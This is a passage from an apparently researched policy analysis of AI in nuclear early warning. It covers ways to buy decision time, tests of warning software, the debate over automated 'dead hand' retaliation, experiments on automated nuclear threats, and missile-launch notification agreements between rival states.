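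The last of these rules would bar any automatic change in force posture (the readiness and position of nuclear forces). Warning software could not start bomber engines, move mobile missiles or raise an alert level without an order from a person. O'Brien argues more generally that AI should be "a decision-aid, not the decision-maker". Written procedures can also be automatic, such as the one that sent up an airborne command post in June 1980.

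Bombers on a runway may have only minutes to escape a submarine's missiles, which is an argument for automatic measures, but a human order need not take long. In the June 1980 alert, officers took less than two minutes to order bomber crews to start their engines.

### Buying time

An answer of "cannot tell" does little harm if leaders can safely wait for a better one. Several proposals aim to make waiting safer, so that less depends on the classifier's output.

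Governments can protect their leaders and forces first. O'Brien recommends mobile command posts, back-up communications and restoring mid-air refuelling to the president's next aircraft, which would let a president stay in the air for hours longer. He also suggests giving missile submarines a "letter of last resort", sealed orders for use if the government no longer exists. He considers these steps affordable and well understood. Governments take most of them in advance, so an enemy would not see them happening during a crisis. If a president moves to an aircraft during a crisis, however, an enemy could mistake this for preparation to strike first.

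Leaders can also wait for detonation reports. An explosion is the first unmistakable evidence of a warhead's type, and the United States already has sensors that detect nuclear explosions. The harm from waiting depends on the target. If one DF-26 is flying towards Guam, the United States could lose an air base but would keep its submarines at sea and its missiles in silos. If hundreds of missiles are flying towards the silos, waiting could mean losing the whole land-based force, but there would be much less doubt that the attack was nuclear. Doubt about warheads is thus greatest when the United States would lose least by waiting. This suggests a rule of waiting whenever the incoming missiles could not destroy the ability to retaliate.

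Waiting for reports of the explosions before responding suits a large nuclear power better than a small one such as Pakistan, which could lose a much larger share of its force to a few missiles. Waiting also fails if the reports cannot reach the leaders, which was one danger of the 2025 strike on Nur Khan.

Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after the leadership's death, provides a precedent. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once someone had switched it on, it monitored Soviet territory for nuclear explosions with radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors. It passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker only if it detected an explosion and had also lost contact with the leadership. A conventional missile could not have met the first condition, so on this point Perimeter was more cautious than a policy of launching on warning.

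The most far-reaching step is to remove the option of launching on warning, as critics of the American posture urge. In a milder version, the United States would keep its missiles able to launch quickly but plan, train and build communications on the assumption that the president will ride out the attack. Either version makes a false positive less likely to lead directly to nuclear war, because the mistake would become clear when the conventional missile landed, before anyone retaliated.

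In Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who both taught nuclear strategy for the US Air Force, warned that absorbing a nuclear first strike means accepting the deaths of many Americans, the possible loss of the country's leaders and damage to the systems that carry launch orders. They thought the United States would need to replace its silo-based missiles with ones that move by road and rail to make this option workable. That would have radically changed a modernisation plan then expected to cost $494 billion over ten years.

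Some of that loss would occur under any policy. Launching American missiles on warning would not stop the warheads already in flight, so most of the first deaths would happen either way, though a quick launch might destroy enemy missiles still on the ground. The main loss from waiting would be the forces and communications that the attack destroys, so protecting them comes first.

### Replaying old alarms and reviewing new software

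Engineers can test a warning system by feeding it reconstructions of past false alarms. The 1979 simulation, the faulty chip's erratic numbers in June 1980, the sunlit clouds of 1983 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995 would each test a different weakness. This is fairly cheap, but it requires a separate test system, because the engineers who recreated the 1980 fault on the live system set off a second alert.

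Good results would prove little by themselves. A program that passed five such tests out of five could still fail on as many as 45% of alarms of that kind. Its designers would also know the famous cases and could tune the program to pass them. It would be harder to prepare for invented variations, or for faults that engineers planted without telling the crew.

Abstention is easier to test than accuracy because the test needs no nuclear examples. The Iskander can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so engineers could replay recorded flights of conventionally armed Iskanders with nothing to indicate which warhead they carried. A program that gave a confident verdict would fail. The test would also have to include missiles that carry only one kind of warhead, because otherwise a program that always abstained would pass.

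Tests like these could form part of a fail-safe review. The Nuclear Threat Initiative defines such a review as comprehensive, independent and periodic, and meant to make nuclear systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. In September 2026 it called for new reviews in every country with nuclear weapons, to take account of AI.

The organisation argued that AI undermines the assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems mostly behave as designed, that people make the important judgements, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. It also said that the people who build the most advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators and policymakers do not understand the models.

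A review limited to nuclear command would miss the conventional command and surveillance systems that also worry Shanahan. A review every few years also cannot keep up with software that changes every few months. A government could require a smaller review before each update, though this would slow repairs. Secrecy is a harder problem. A rival cannot inspect the results, and an "independent" reviewer would need the same government's permission to see the system, so a review is more useful for finding faults in a government's own systems than for reassuring other countries.

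### The case against restraint

Opponents argue that delay could invite an attack. An enemy who expects the United States to wait may hope to destroy its silos, bombers and leaders before anyone gives an order. The surviving submarines are little use if the order never comes. This is a serious reason to protect command posts and communications before changing the policy. Once they are protected, the argument for launching on warning is weaker, because the enemy would still have to expect retaliation from submarines it cannot find.

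The argument against waiting is much stronger for a state with a few missiles at known sites, because it might lose all of them if it waits. Urging its leaders to be patient does not change that. To wait more safely, they would first need mobile or hidden forces, which take years to build and are harder for others to observe.

An enemy might also exploit a known rule. If a government announced that it would wait when fewer than 20 missiles were coming, the enemy could fire 19, some of them nuclear, at radars and command posts to weaken the response to a second wave. A rule based on what the missiles could destroy would be harder to exploit, since an attack on the command system would not qualify for waiting. But under that rule, a conventional attack on command posts would call for the fastest response, which is the situation that Posen and Acton fear most.

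Keeping the rule secret would make it harder to exploit, but officers might then doubt whether their leaders would follow it. Neither secrecy nor openness removes the risk that an enemy will use the rule to delay retaliation. The enemy gains very little from that delay if the target can retaliate just as heavily an hour later.

### The argument for automated retaliation

Lowther and McGiffin draw the opposite conclusion from the shortage of time. They cite a RAND engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile might give only six minutes' warning. Stealthy cruise missiles might give none. They fear that no president could understand such an attack, decide on a response and order it in time, and that an enemy who believed this might attack.

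Lowther and McGiffin proposed that the president choose responses in advance. An AI system would then detect an attack, select the approved response that fitted it and direct the forces. This goes further than Perimeter, because the system would assess the incoming threat itself. They also considered striking first on intelligence of an imminent attack, and placing missiles near rivals to shorten their warning time too. They admitted that AI has many failures and that a nuclear system could not learn by repeated practice, as a program can with the board game Go. They made the case again in March 2024 in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, in War on the Rocks.

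O'Brien replied that the threat was less new than claimed. Over a long distance, Russia's Avangard hypersonic glider is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so leaders have more time, though they know less about its target. Submarines could already fire cruise missiles at Washington during the Cold War. Poseidon, Russia's nuclear torpedo, could threaten ports but could not reach a command centre in Nebraska, which is far inland.

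O'Brien doubts that software could cope with the data. An enemy has every reason to feed false information to sensors before a crisis, and a conventional war may destroy sensors and communications that nuclear warning also uses. A Go program doesn't face these problems, because both players can see every piece on the board. O'Brien argues that if engineers make the system cautious enough to ignore missing data, it may fail to respond to the surprise attack it was built for.

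Doubt about warheads makes it even harder for a president to choose automated responses in advance, because the president would have to specify what the system should do about a missile that might be nuclear. An instruction to retaliate would turn some conventional attacks into nuclear wars. An instruction to wait would give up the speed that justified automation, and an instruction to ask the president would bring back the human decision that automation had removed.

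Lowther and McGiffin want automation for deterrence. A government might also want it for coercion. Carrying out a nuclear threat against a nuclear-armed country is close to suicidal, so the target may think the threat is a bluff. A computer that will fire regardless could make the threat more convincing. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three experiments in Britain.

All three used a story set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. In the first version, President Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian troops but does not mention nuclear weapons. In the other versions, he threatens to respond with at least one nuclear weapon, aimed at Britain or other European countries. In some of these he keeps the decision to launch himself, and in others an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO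 missile launch or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence confirms that the threat is in place.

| | Participants | Was the automated threat more believable than the human one? | Did it make people less willing to cross Putin's line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 800 members of the public | Yes, by about 12 percentage points | Yes |
| February 2024 | About 1,060 members of the public | Yes | No significant difference |
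| October 2024 | 117 members of Parliament | No significant difference | Yes, by about 9 percentage points |

Everyone read the vague threat first. In the public experiments, each participant then read one of the two explicit threats, chosen at random. The members of Parliament read both, in random order, because there were few of them. For the second and third experiments, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentence in which a computer "rather than Putin" makes the final decision, since it might have exaggerated the difference.

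Making a nuclear threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the first experiment, 35% of participants thought nuclear use more likely than not after a vague threat, compared with 56% after an explicit one. Support for using missiles and aircraft to defend Estonia fell from 54% to 45%. Automation then raised the share who strongly opposed crossing the line from 11% to 20%, and raised the estimated chance of an accidental nuclear launch by more than 13 percentage points.

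The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% with or without automation, and saw no significant difference in the risk of an accident. Yet they were less willing to cross Putin's line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain about how a computer would behave, or may have thought that an unprecedented threat would make backing down easier to justify. Their *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) summarises the study as showing that automated threats were more credible and more effective. The claim about credibility holds for the public but not for the MPs.

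There is evidence that automation strengthens a threat, but it is uneven, and all of it comes from people reading a story. In the story, intelligence agencies confirm that the system is on, which removes an important doubt. A real government would have to prove this to its enemy. It might find it easier to announce an automatic system and secretly keep a person in charge, and an enemy who suspected this would have less reason to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that such uncertainty could weaken the threat.

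They say their findings do not suggest that any state should adopt automation, but they fear that some government might be tempted to. Horowitz and colleagues argued in 2019 that the temptation is greatest for states that doubt their nuclear forces would survive a first strike. If so, forces that can survive an attack give a state more time to decide and also weaken the case for handing the decision to a machine.

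In the experiments, Russia's imaginary system would fire a nuclear weapon on detecting any NATO missile or strike aircraft, without needing to identify the warhead. One conventional missile or a false alarm would be enough to set it off.

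## What can rival states tell one another in advance?

The people who load a missile know which warhead it carries, and their government can choose to tell other states. Diplomats use the term "confidence-building measure" for any step a state takes to make its forces or intentions easier for others to interpret correctly.

Advance disclosures between rival states can give a classifier information that no sensor can collect. Even when the sensor data are equally likely for a nuclear and a conventional warhead (a likelihood ratio of 1), a credible statement about the missile can have a ratio well away from 1. But the disclosure measures now in force mostly help distinguish a test from an attack, which is an easier problem.

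### How a launch notice works

The model for advance notice is an agreement the United States and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow in May 1988, *Notifications of Launches of Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles and Submarine-Launched Ballistic Missiles* (1988). It requires each side to give the other at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of these missiles.

The government planning a test declares the date, the launch area and the area where the missile will come down. For a launch at sea, it only has to name the body of water or the quarter of the ocean. The declared impact area can be any size. The message goes through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in Washington and Moscow that exchange arms-control notices. The message stays valid for four days, so a short postponement doesn't require a new one.

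The receiving government then has to pass the details to its warning crews, a step the agreement does not mention. When a satellite detects the launch, the crew can compare its time and place with those in the notice. Radar tracking later shows whether the missile is heading for the announced area.

The notice does not have to name the missile type or the warhead. The 1991 START treaty added a requirement to name the type, but not to state what the missile would carry in wartime.

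The American warning manual that Hayes analysed has a separate category for launches that crews know about in advance. It covers planned American and Canadian launches, scheduled foreign launches from American and Canadian test ranges, and a class of research rockets that the sensors might detect by chance. A Russian test from a Russian range falls outside this category, so the crew has to compare it with the advance notice of the launch.

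A notice is useful evidence because governments rarely announce an attack. Suppose a country announces 95% of its tests, and would send a false notice as cover for 5% of its attacks. A matching notice is then 19 times as likely before a test as before an attack, so it divides the odds of an attack by 19. If there is no notice, the odds go up by the same factor.

| Share of tests announced | Odds of attack after a matching notice | Odds of attack with no notice |
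|---|---|---|
| 50% | Divided by 10 | Multiplied by 1.9 |
| 95% | Divided by 19 | Multiplied by 19 |
| 99% | Divided by 20 | Multiplied by 95 |

As a country announces more of its tests, an unannounced launch becomes much more alarming. That alarm is useful if the country sent no notice, but dangerous if it sent one that did not reach the right people, as happened with Norway's notice in 1995.

A program that uses these notices could also learn to dismiss every launch that matches one, because its records would contain many harmless matches and no attacks disguised as announced launches. Crews can guard against this by tracking the missile to confirm that it comes down where the notice predicted.

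Notices do not separate nuclear from conventional strikes, because in a war neither side would normally announce either kind.

### Four agreements and their gaps

Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Miscalculation*, compare the main arrangements.

| | What states announce | When | Channel | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Russia, 1988 | Intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles | At least 24 hours ahead | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | In force, and notices probably continue |
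| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 | Ballistic missiles and space rockets | Before launch | Confidential exchange among subscribing states | About 150 subscribers, with uneven compliance |
| India and Pakistan, 2005 | Surface-to-surface ballistic missile tests | At least 72 hours before a five-day window | Foreign ministries and high commissions | No known withdrawal, but uneven compliance |
| Russia and China, 2009 | Space rockets, and ballistic missiles with ranges above 2,000 km fired in certain directions | 24 hours to 30 days ahead | Confidential exchange between the governments | Extended to December 2030 |

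The 1988 American–Russian notification agreement has outlasted the treaties limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, the last of which, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. Russia promised in 2023 to keep sending notices under the agreement, according to China Daily, and the State Department wrote in 2025 that the agreement did not depend on New START. Neither side has accused the other of stopping, and Alberque and colleagues infer from this that notices have continued. That is weak evidence, since the notices are confidential. Legally, either country must give 12 months' written notice to leave, so a country that gave notice on the day New START expired would still be bound by the agreement.

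Under the voluntary Hague Code, states are meant to give advance notice of a missile's general class, launch area, direction and launch window. China, Pakistan, North Korea, Iran and Israel have not joined. Russia began sending notices in 2004 and stopped in 2008, complaining that the United States was not complying. The United States started in 2010. Alberque and colleagues could not tell from public sources whether either country complies now.

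Russia wanted the 2009 agreement with China because China fires many of its long-range test missiles north or north-east, towards Russian territory. The agreement covers Chinese launches to the west, north-west, north and north-east. Because its range threshold is 2,000 km, it includes regional missiles such as the DF-26, which the 1988 agreement would leave out. But each country is allowed to keep two launches a year secret, so an unannounced launch could be one of those.

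India and Pakistan went further by agreeing to keep the flight path of a test at least 40 km from their border and the impact point at least 75 km away. A crew can check these distances with radar, without trusting the notice. However, a single window may cover several launches, so an attack could be disguised as a test.

None of the four agreements covers cruise missiles, so India had no duty to announce BrahMos tests. Advance notice could not have covered the accidental launch of 2022 anyway. A call during the missile's flight might have helped, but Alberque and colleagues report that India did not use its hotlines. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to tell each other immediately about unexplained missile incidents and interference with warning systems. Such an agreement helps only if the call is made in time, and at Nur Khan in 2025 the callers would have had about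 half a minute.

### The joint warning centre

The most ambitious plan was for a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would have worked in the same room. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed on the idea in 1998, and the two governments signed a memorandum to create the center in June 2000. Sixteen Americans and 19 Russians would have run it day and night, with 62 more Russians in support.

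Each country would have shared the time and place of any launch its own warning system detected, along with the missile's general class, its direction, and where and when it would land. The exchange would have started with American and Russian long-range missiles and later included shorter-range ones and other countries' launches. A second agreement, in December 2000, added notices before and after launches.

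The centre never opened. The two sides disagreed about funding, taxes and legal liability, and President George W. Bush gave priority to missile defence. Russia refused to carry out the December agreement while the United States went ahead with its missile-defence plans in Europe. Talks resumed under President Obama but made no progress, and the governments dropped the project after Russia violated the treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

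Such a centre would be useful to Russia now because Russia has so few working satellites. American data could show Russian officers that a flash on a failing sensor was a false alarm. If they suspected the United States of attacking, though, they might not believe American data showing no launch. They would have less reason to doubt American data about a third country's missile. The shared data would not include the warhead type in either case.

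### What China announced in July 2026

China has no formal launch-notification agreement with the United States. On 6 July 2026, one of its nuclear-powered submarines fired a strategic missile into the Pacific. A State Department official complained that Washington had received only a few hours' notice and too little detail, and said that the other four recognised nuclear-weapon states had higher standards, according to AsiaOne's *US criticises China for short notice ahead of missile test* (2026). China maintained that it had informed the relevant countries, according to Geo News' *China says successfully conducted test missile launch in Pacific Ocean* (2026), which is compatible with the US complaint about the timing and detail of the notice.

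A few hours' notice is enough for a warning centre to prepare if the message goes straight there, but a message sent through an embassy and two ministries could easily arrive after the missile.

The Chinese navy also said that the missile had carried a "training simulation warhead", according to The Jakarta Post's *China says successfully conducted test missile launch in Pacific Ocean* (2026). The statement was unusually direct about the warhead, but the navy made it after the missile had landed.

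China had also given advance notice before a Pacific test in September 2024, reportedly to the United States, Australia, France, Japan and New Zealand. It seems willing to announce some tests but not to promise that it always will. Alberque and colleagues suggest that Beijing may fear that advance notice would help American intelligence prepare to watch the launch. China also relies on concealment to protect its mobile missiles, and regular notices could reveal patterns in how it tests them.

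China routinely warns aircraft and ships to stay out of danger areas. These warnings need not state the cause of the danger, but Alberque and colleagues propose using AI to match them with known launches and predict future launches. A warning crew could then learn that a certain closure usually comes before a missile test. This would be a good use of machine learning, because there are many examples and the correct answer is soon known. The system would also be easy to fool, since a government can close an area of sea with little effort.

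In August 2026 the United States and 40 other countries called on all states to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile and space launches. The notice would include the class of missile but not the warhead. Neither Russia nor China appears among the signatories in Sputnik's *美国及另外40国呼吁对发射弹道导弹进行提前通报* (2026). Russia's foreign ministry dismissed the appeal ten days later, according to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). Russia must already give the United States 24 hours' notice of its long-range missile launches, and its rejection of the wider appeal does not mean that it has stopped doing so.

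### Making nuclear and conventional weapons look different

Some arms-control rules have applied to the weapon itself. Under the 1991 START treaty, a conventional air-launched cruise missile with a range above 600 km was exempt from the limits on nuclear ones only if inspectors could tell the two apart. The treaty also required visible differences between categories of heavy bomber. Each country exhibited its aircraft and missiles so that the other's inspectors could examine them and record those differences.

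This solves part of the classifier's problem by changing the weapons themselves. If every nuclear version has a feature that the conventional version lacks, image-recognition software can learn to tell them apart. But for early warning, the feature has to be visible while the missile is in flight. A different wing attachment helps an inspector on an airfield and may show up in a satellite photograph, but a radar tracking the missile would probably not detect it.

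The two sides can also disagree about whether a difference is good enough. Under New START, the United States converted some B-52H bombers to a conventional role and disabled some launch tubes on its missile submarines. Russia complained that it could not confirm the changes were permanent.

New START inspectors could also use neutron detectors to check that an object on a missile was not nuclear when its owner had declared it conventional. This is easier than proving that a warhead is genuine, because the owner has no weapon design to hide. If the detector finds no neutrons above the background, the object probably contains no plutonium weapon. Uranium weapons can be much harder to detect this way.

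An inspection result can also go out of date. Crews can change the DF-26's warhead without changing the missile, so a morning check would not establish what it carried that night. Inspectors would have to put a tamper-evident seal on the payload door or stay and watch the door. Either might work for missiles in storage during peacetime, but an army would not let foreign inspectors accompany its launchers in a war. The American and Russian inspections stopped in 2020, during the pandemic, and never resumed. China was not a party to either treaty.

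### Could AI verify a warhead?

In 2025 researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy reported a deep-learning method for verifying nuclear warheads. The method was meant to let inspectors confirm that a warhead was genuine without learning its design.

Researchers trained a neural network on simulated radiation from many arrangements of nuclear material. In their scheme, a polythene wall with 400 holes stands between the object and the detectors and scrambles the pattern of neutrons. Inspectors cannot reconstruct the warhead's shape from the scrambled pattern, but the network can still classify the material as weapons-grade or not. Cryptographers call this kind of method a zero-knowledge proof, because one side proves a claim without revealing the information behind it.

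The scheme could be valuable for dismantling warheads under a treaty, but it cannot help a warning centre during an attack because the owner has to bring the object to the equipment and leave it there while the detectors collect enough neutrons.

The two governments would also have to cooperate to build the system, because both would have to trust the detectors, the wall, the software and the training data. An inspector would worry that the owner had trained the network to accept a fake, while the owner would worry that the equipment secretly recorded the warhead's design. If the training data were simulated, there would also be doubt about whether the network worked on real warheads, so someone would eventually have to test it on real ones supplied by the owner.

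### Acton's proposals

Declarations would be easier to arrange than inspections. In the Carnegie Endowment edition of his study, Acton proposes that the United States, China and Russia declare whether each type of missile and aircraft is nuclear, conventional or dual-capable. The declarations could be public or private, and the states would update them as their weapons changed.

Declarations would help most with weapons whose role outsiders dispute, such as China's DF-17 and DF-27. Suppose analysts think that if a nuclear version of a missile exists, one in ten of the missiles fired would be nuclear. If China then declares that there is no nuclear version, and the analysts give that statement a 90% chance of being true, the chance that any one of these missiles is nuclear falls from 10% to 1%. A declaration that the DF-26 is dual-capable would not help, because that is already well known.

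The calculation depends on trust, which is scarce. Russian officials and experts have worried that future American hypersonic gliders will be dual-capable, even though the United States has said they will carry only conventional warheads. Acton therefore recommends that governments hold talks alongside the declarations, so that each can explain why the others should believe it.

Acton also suggests private discussions of visible differences between nuclear and conventional units. Russia or China might reveal, for example, that its nuclear missiles usually travel with different support vehicles. Analysts could use that clue before a launch and train image-recognition software to detect it. But it would also help the United States find and destroy the nuclear missiles. Acton expects such talks to succeed only as part of arms control that makes each side more confident that its nuclear forces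 are safe.

In a crisis, a government could give verbal assurances. If no American aircraft carried nuclear weapons, the United States could announce this and repeat it until loading began. Suppose it would give the assurance in 90% of cases where the aircraft were conventionally armed, and give it falsely in 60% of cases where they were nuclear-armed. A rival that initially put the chance of nuclear weapons at 10% would lower its estimate only to 7% after hearing the assurance, but would raise it to 31% if the announcements stopped. The United States might stop them for a harmless reason, such as keeping an operation secret, and alarm its rival by accident.

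Acton's most ambitious proposal is a joint promise not to acquire intercontinental missiles whose warhead type is unclear to other states. Russia could keep its intercontinental glider, Avangard, as a purely nuclear weapon, and the United States would give up plans for conventional gliders of that range. Acton admits that Russia and China probably want ambiguous intercontinental missiles more than the United States does, so he would pair the promise with something they value. Agreement has become harder to reach since 2020 because of China's DF-27. China would now have to limit a missile already in service or convince others that it will never have a nuclear version.

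Some of his recommendations don't need a rival's agreement. He wants American planners to assume that each side may misjudge the other's warheads. Before approving a strike with or against dual-capable weapons, officials would receive a written assessment of the escalation risk, including how confident analysts were about the enemy's warheads. Commanders could also keep some aircraft out of a conventional war and reserve them for nuclear missions. If a rival learned this and believed it, they would have less reason to fear the aircraft used in the conventional war.

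### Pledges about AI

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This commitment requires no change to the software in a warning centre. The United States, Britain and France had made a broader pledge in 2022, to keep human control of actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" could extend the pledge to warning software, but only if governments specified which actions were critical. For example, they might require an officer to see the satellite and radar results separately before a warning goes up the chain of command.

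The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements must turn the broad principle into "operational safeguards". But a rival could not easily check whether a centre had adopted them, because software leaves no trace that a satellite could photograph, and a government would be reluctant to let foreign inspectors examine its warning system.

In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command. Its disarmament committee had approved the text by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it. The vote is good evidence that most states want a public commitment to human control, but the resolution does not bind the states that would have to keep that commitment, including the United States and Russia, which have the most experience of launch on warning.

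The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had another chance to discuss such commitments at their 2026 review conference, which was due to begin on 27 April. These conferences usually work by consensus, so one nuclear-armed member can block strong wording. An agreed text would affect a warning centre only if a government then rewrote the centre's procedures.

The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) hold regular talks and, as a smaller group, might agree on more. Experts met in Cairo in December 2025 and planned another meeting before the conference, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. China has supported general statements in these talks but avoided a binding duty to announce its missile tests. Alberque and colleagues suggest that Britain propose a joint statement in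 favour of launch notices. Such a statement would be more useful to warning crews than another one about human control, because crews could compare each notice with what they detected.

### Sharing warning procedures

Hayes proposes that nuclear-armed states show one another how their warning systems work. He found that the American manual uses many specialised terms that rivals, and even some allies, do not share. It defines "strategic warning" as notice that hostilities may be imminent, and this notice could come minutes or days ahead. Nuclear strategists usually use the term to mean longer-range warning of what an enemy might do. American and Chinese officers could therefore use the term on a hotline and mean different things.

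Rival states could write a common glossary with little effort, and it would reveal few secrets. Officers could agree on separate terms for "we detected a missile", "we think it will land on our territory" and "we think it is nuclear". In a crisis, a report that a missile had been detected would then be harder to mistake for a report that it was thought to be nuclear. Warning software could display the same terms.

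Full procedures are more sensitive. If Russia knew exactly what evidence the United States required before issuing a warning, it might learn how to imitate an attack or hide one. The American manual became public with parts blacked out, so a government can explain its reasoning without publishing its thresholds. Hayes considers sharing procedures a necessary minimum under the laws of armed conflict. States that reject this legal view would still have practical reasons to share them.

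Published procedures could also reassure a rival more than a national fail-safe review whose results stay secret, though the rival still could not be sure that officers followed the procedures.

### Lies, wartime secrecy and deliberate doubt

A government has little reason to lie about a routine test, because other countries can watch the missile land and will distrust its next notice if it lied. In a war, one successful lie could help a government much more than a reputation for honesty. An attacker might describe a nuclear strike as conventional to delay the response. The target would therefore have to discount such statements most heavily during a war, when it would most need to know the warhead type.

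Even an honest government may prefer not to announce in wartime that a salvo is conventional, because the announcement would warn the enemy to move aircraft, hide launchers or prepare missile defences. The announcement could also come too late to change anything. Russia gave 30 minutes' notice of the first Oreshnik launch, but it was attacking a country that could do little to stop the missile. It would lose more militarily by warning NATO before a strike on a NATO air base.

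General assurances reveal less. A government could state at the start of a war that it had not loaded nuclear warheads on its regional missiles, without revealing when or where it would fire them. An enemy might then attack the missiles with less fear of escalation, a disadvantage for a state that benefits from doubt about its warheads. North Korea has the strongest reason to refuse, because uncertainty may protect its small nuclear force.

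As China's intercontinental force grows, it should have less to lose than it once did by disclosing which of its regional missiles are nuclear. But uncertainty about which ones are nuclear still discourages attacks on its conventional missiles, and Beijing may decide that this protection is worth the risk of a misunderstanding.
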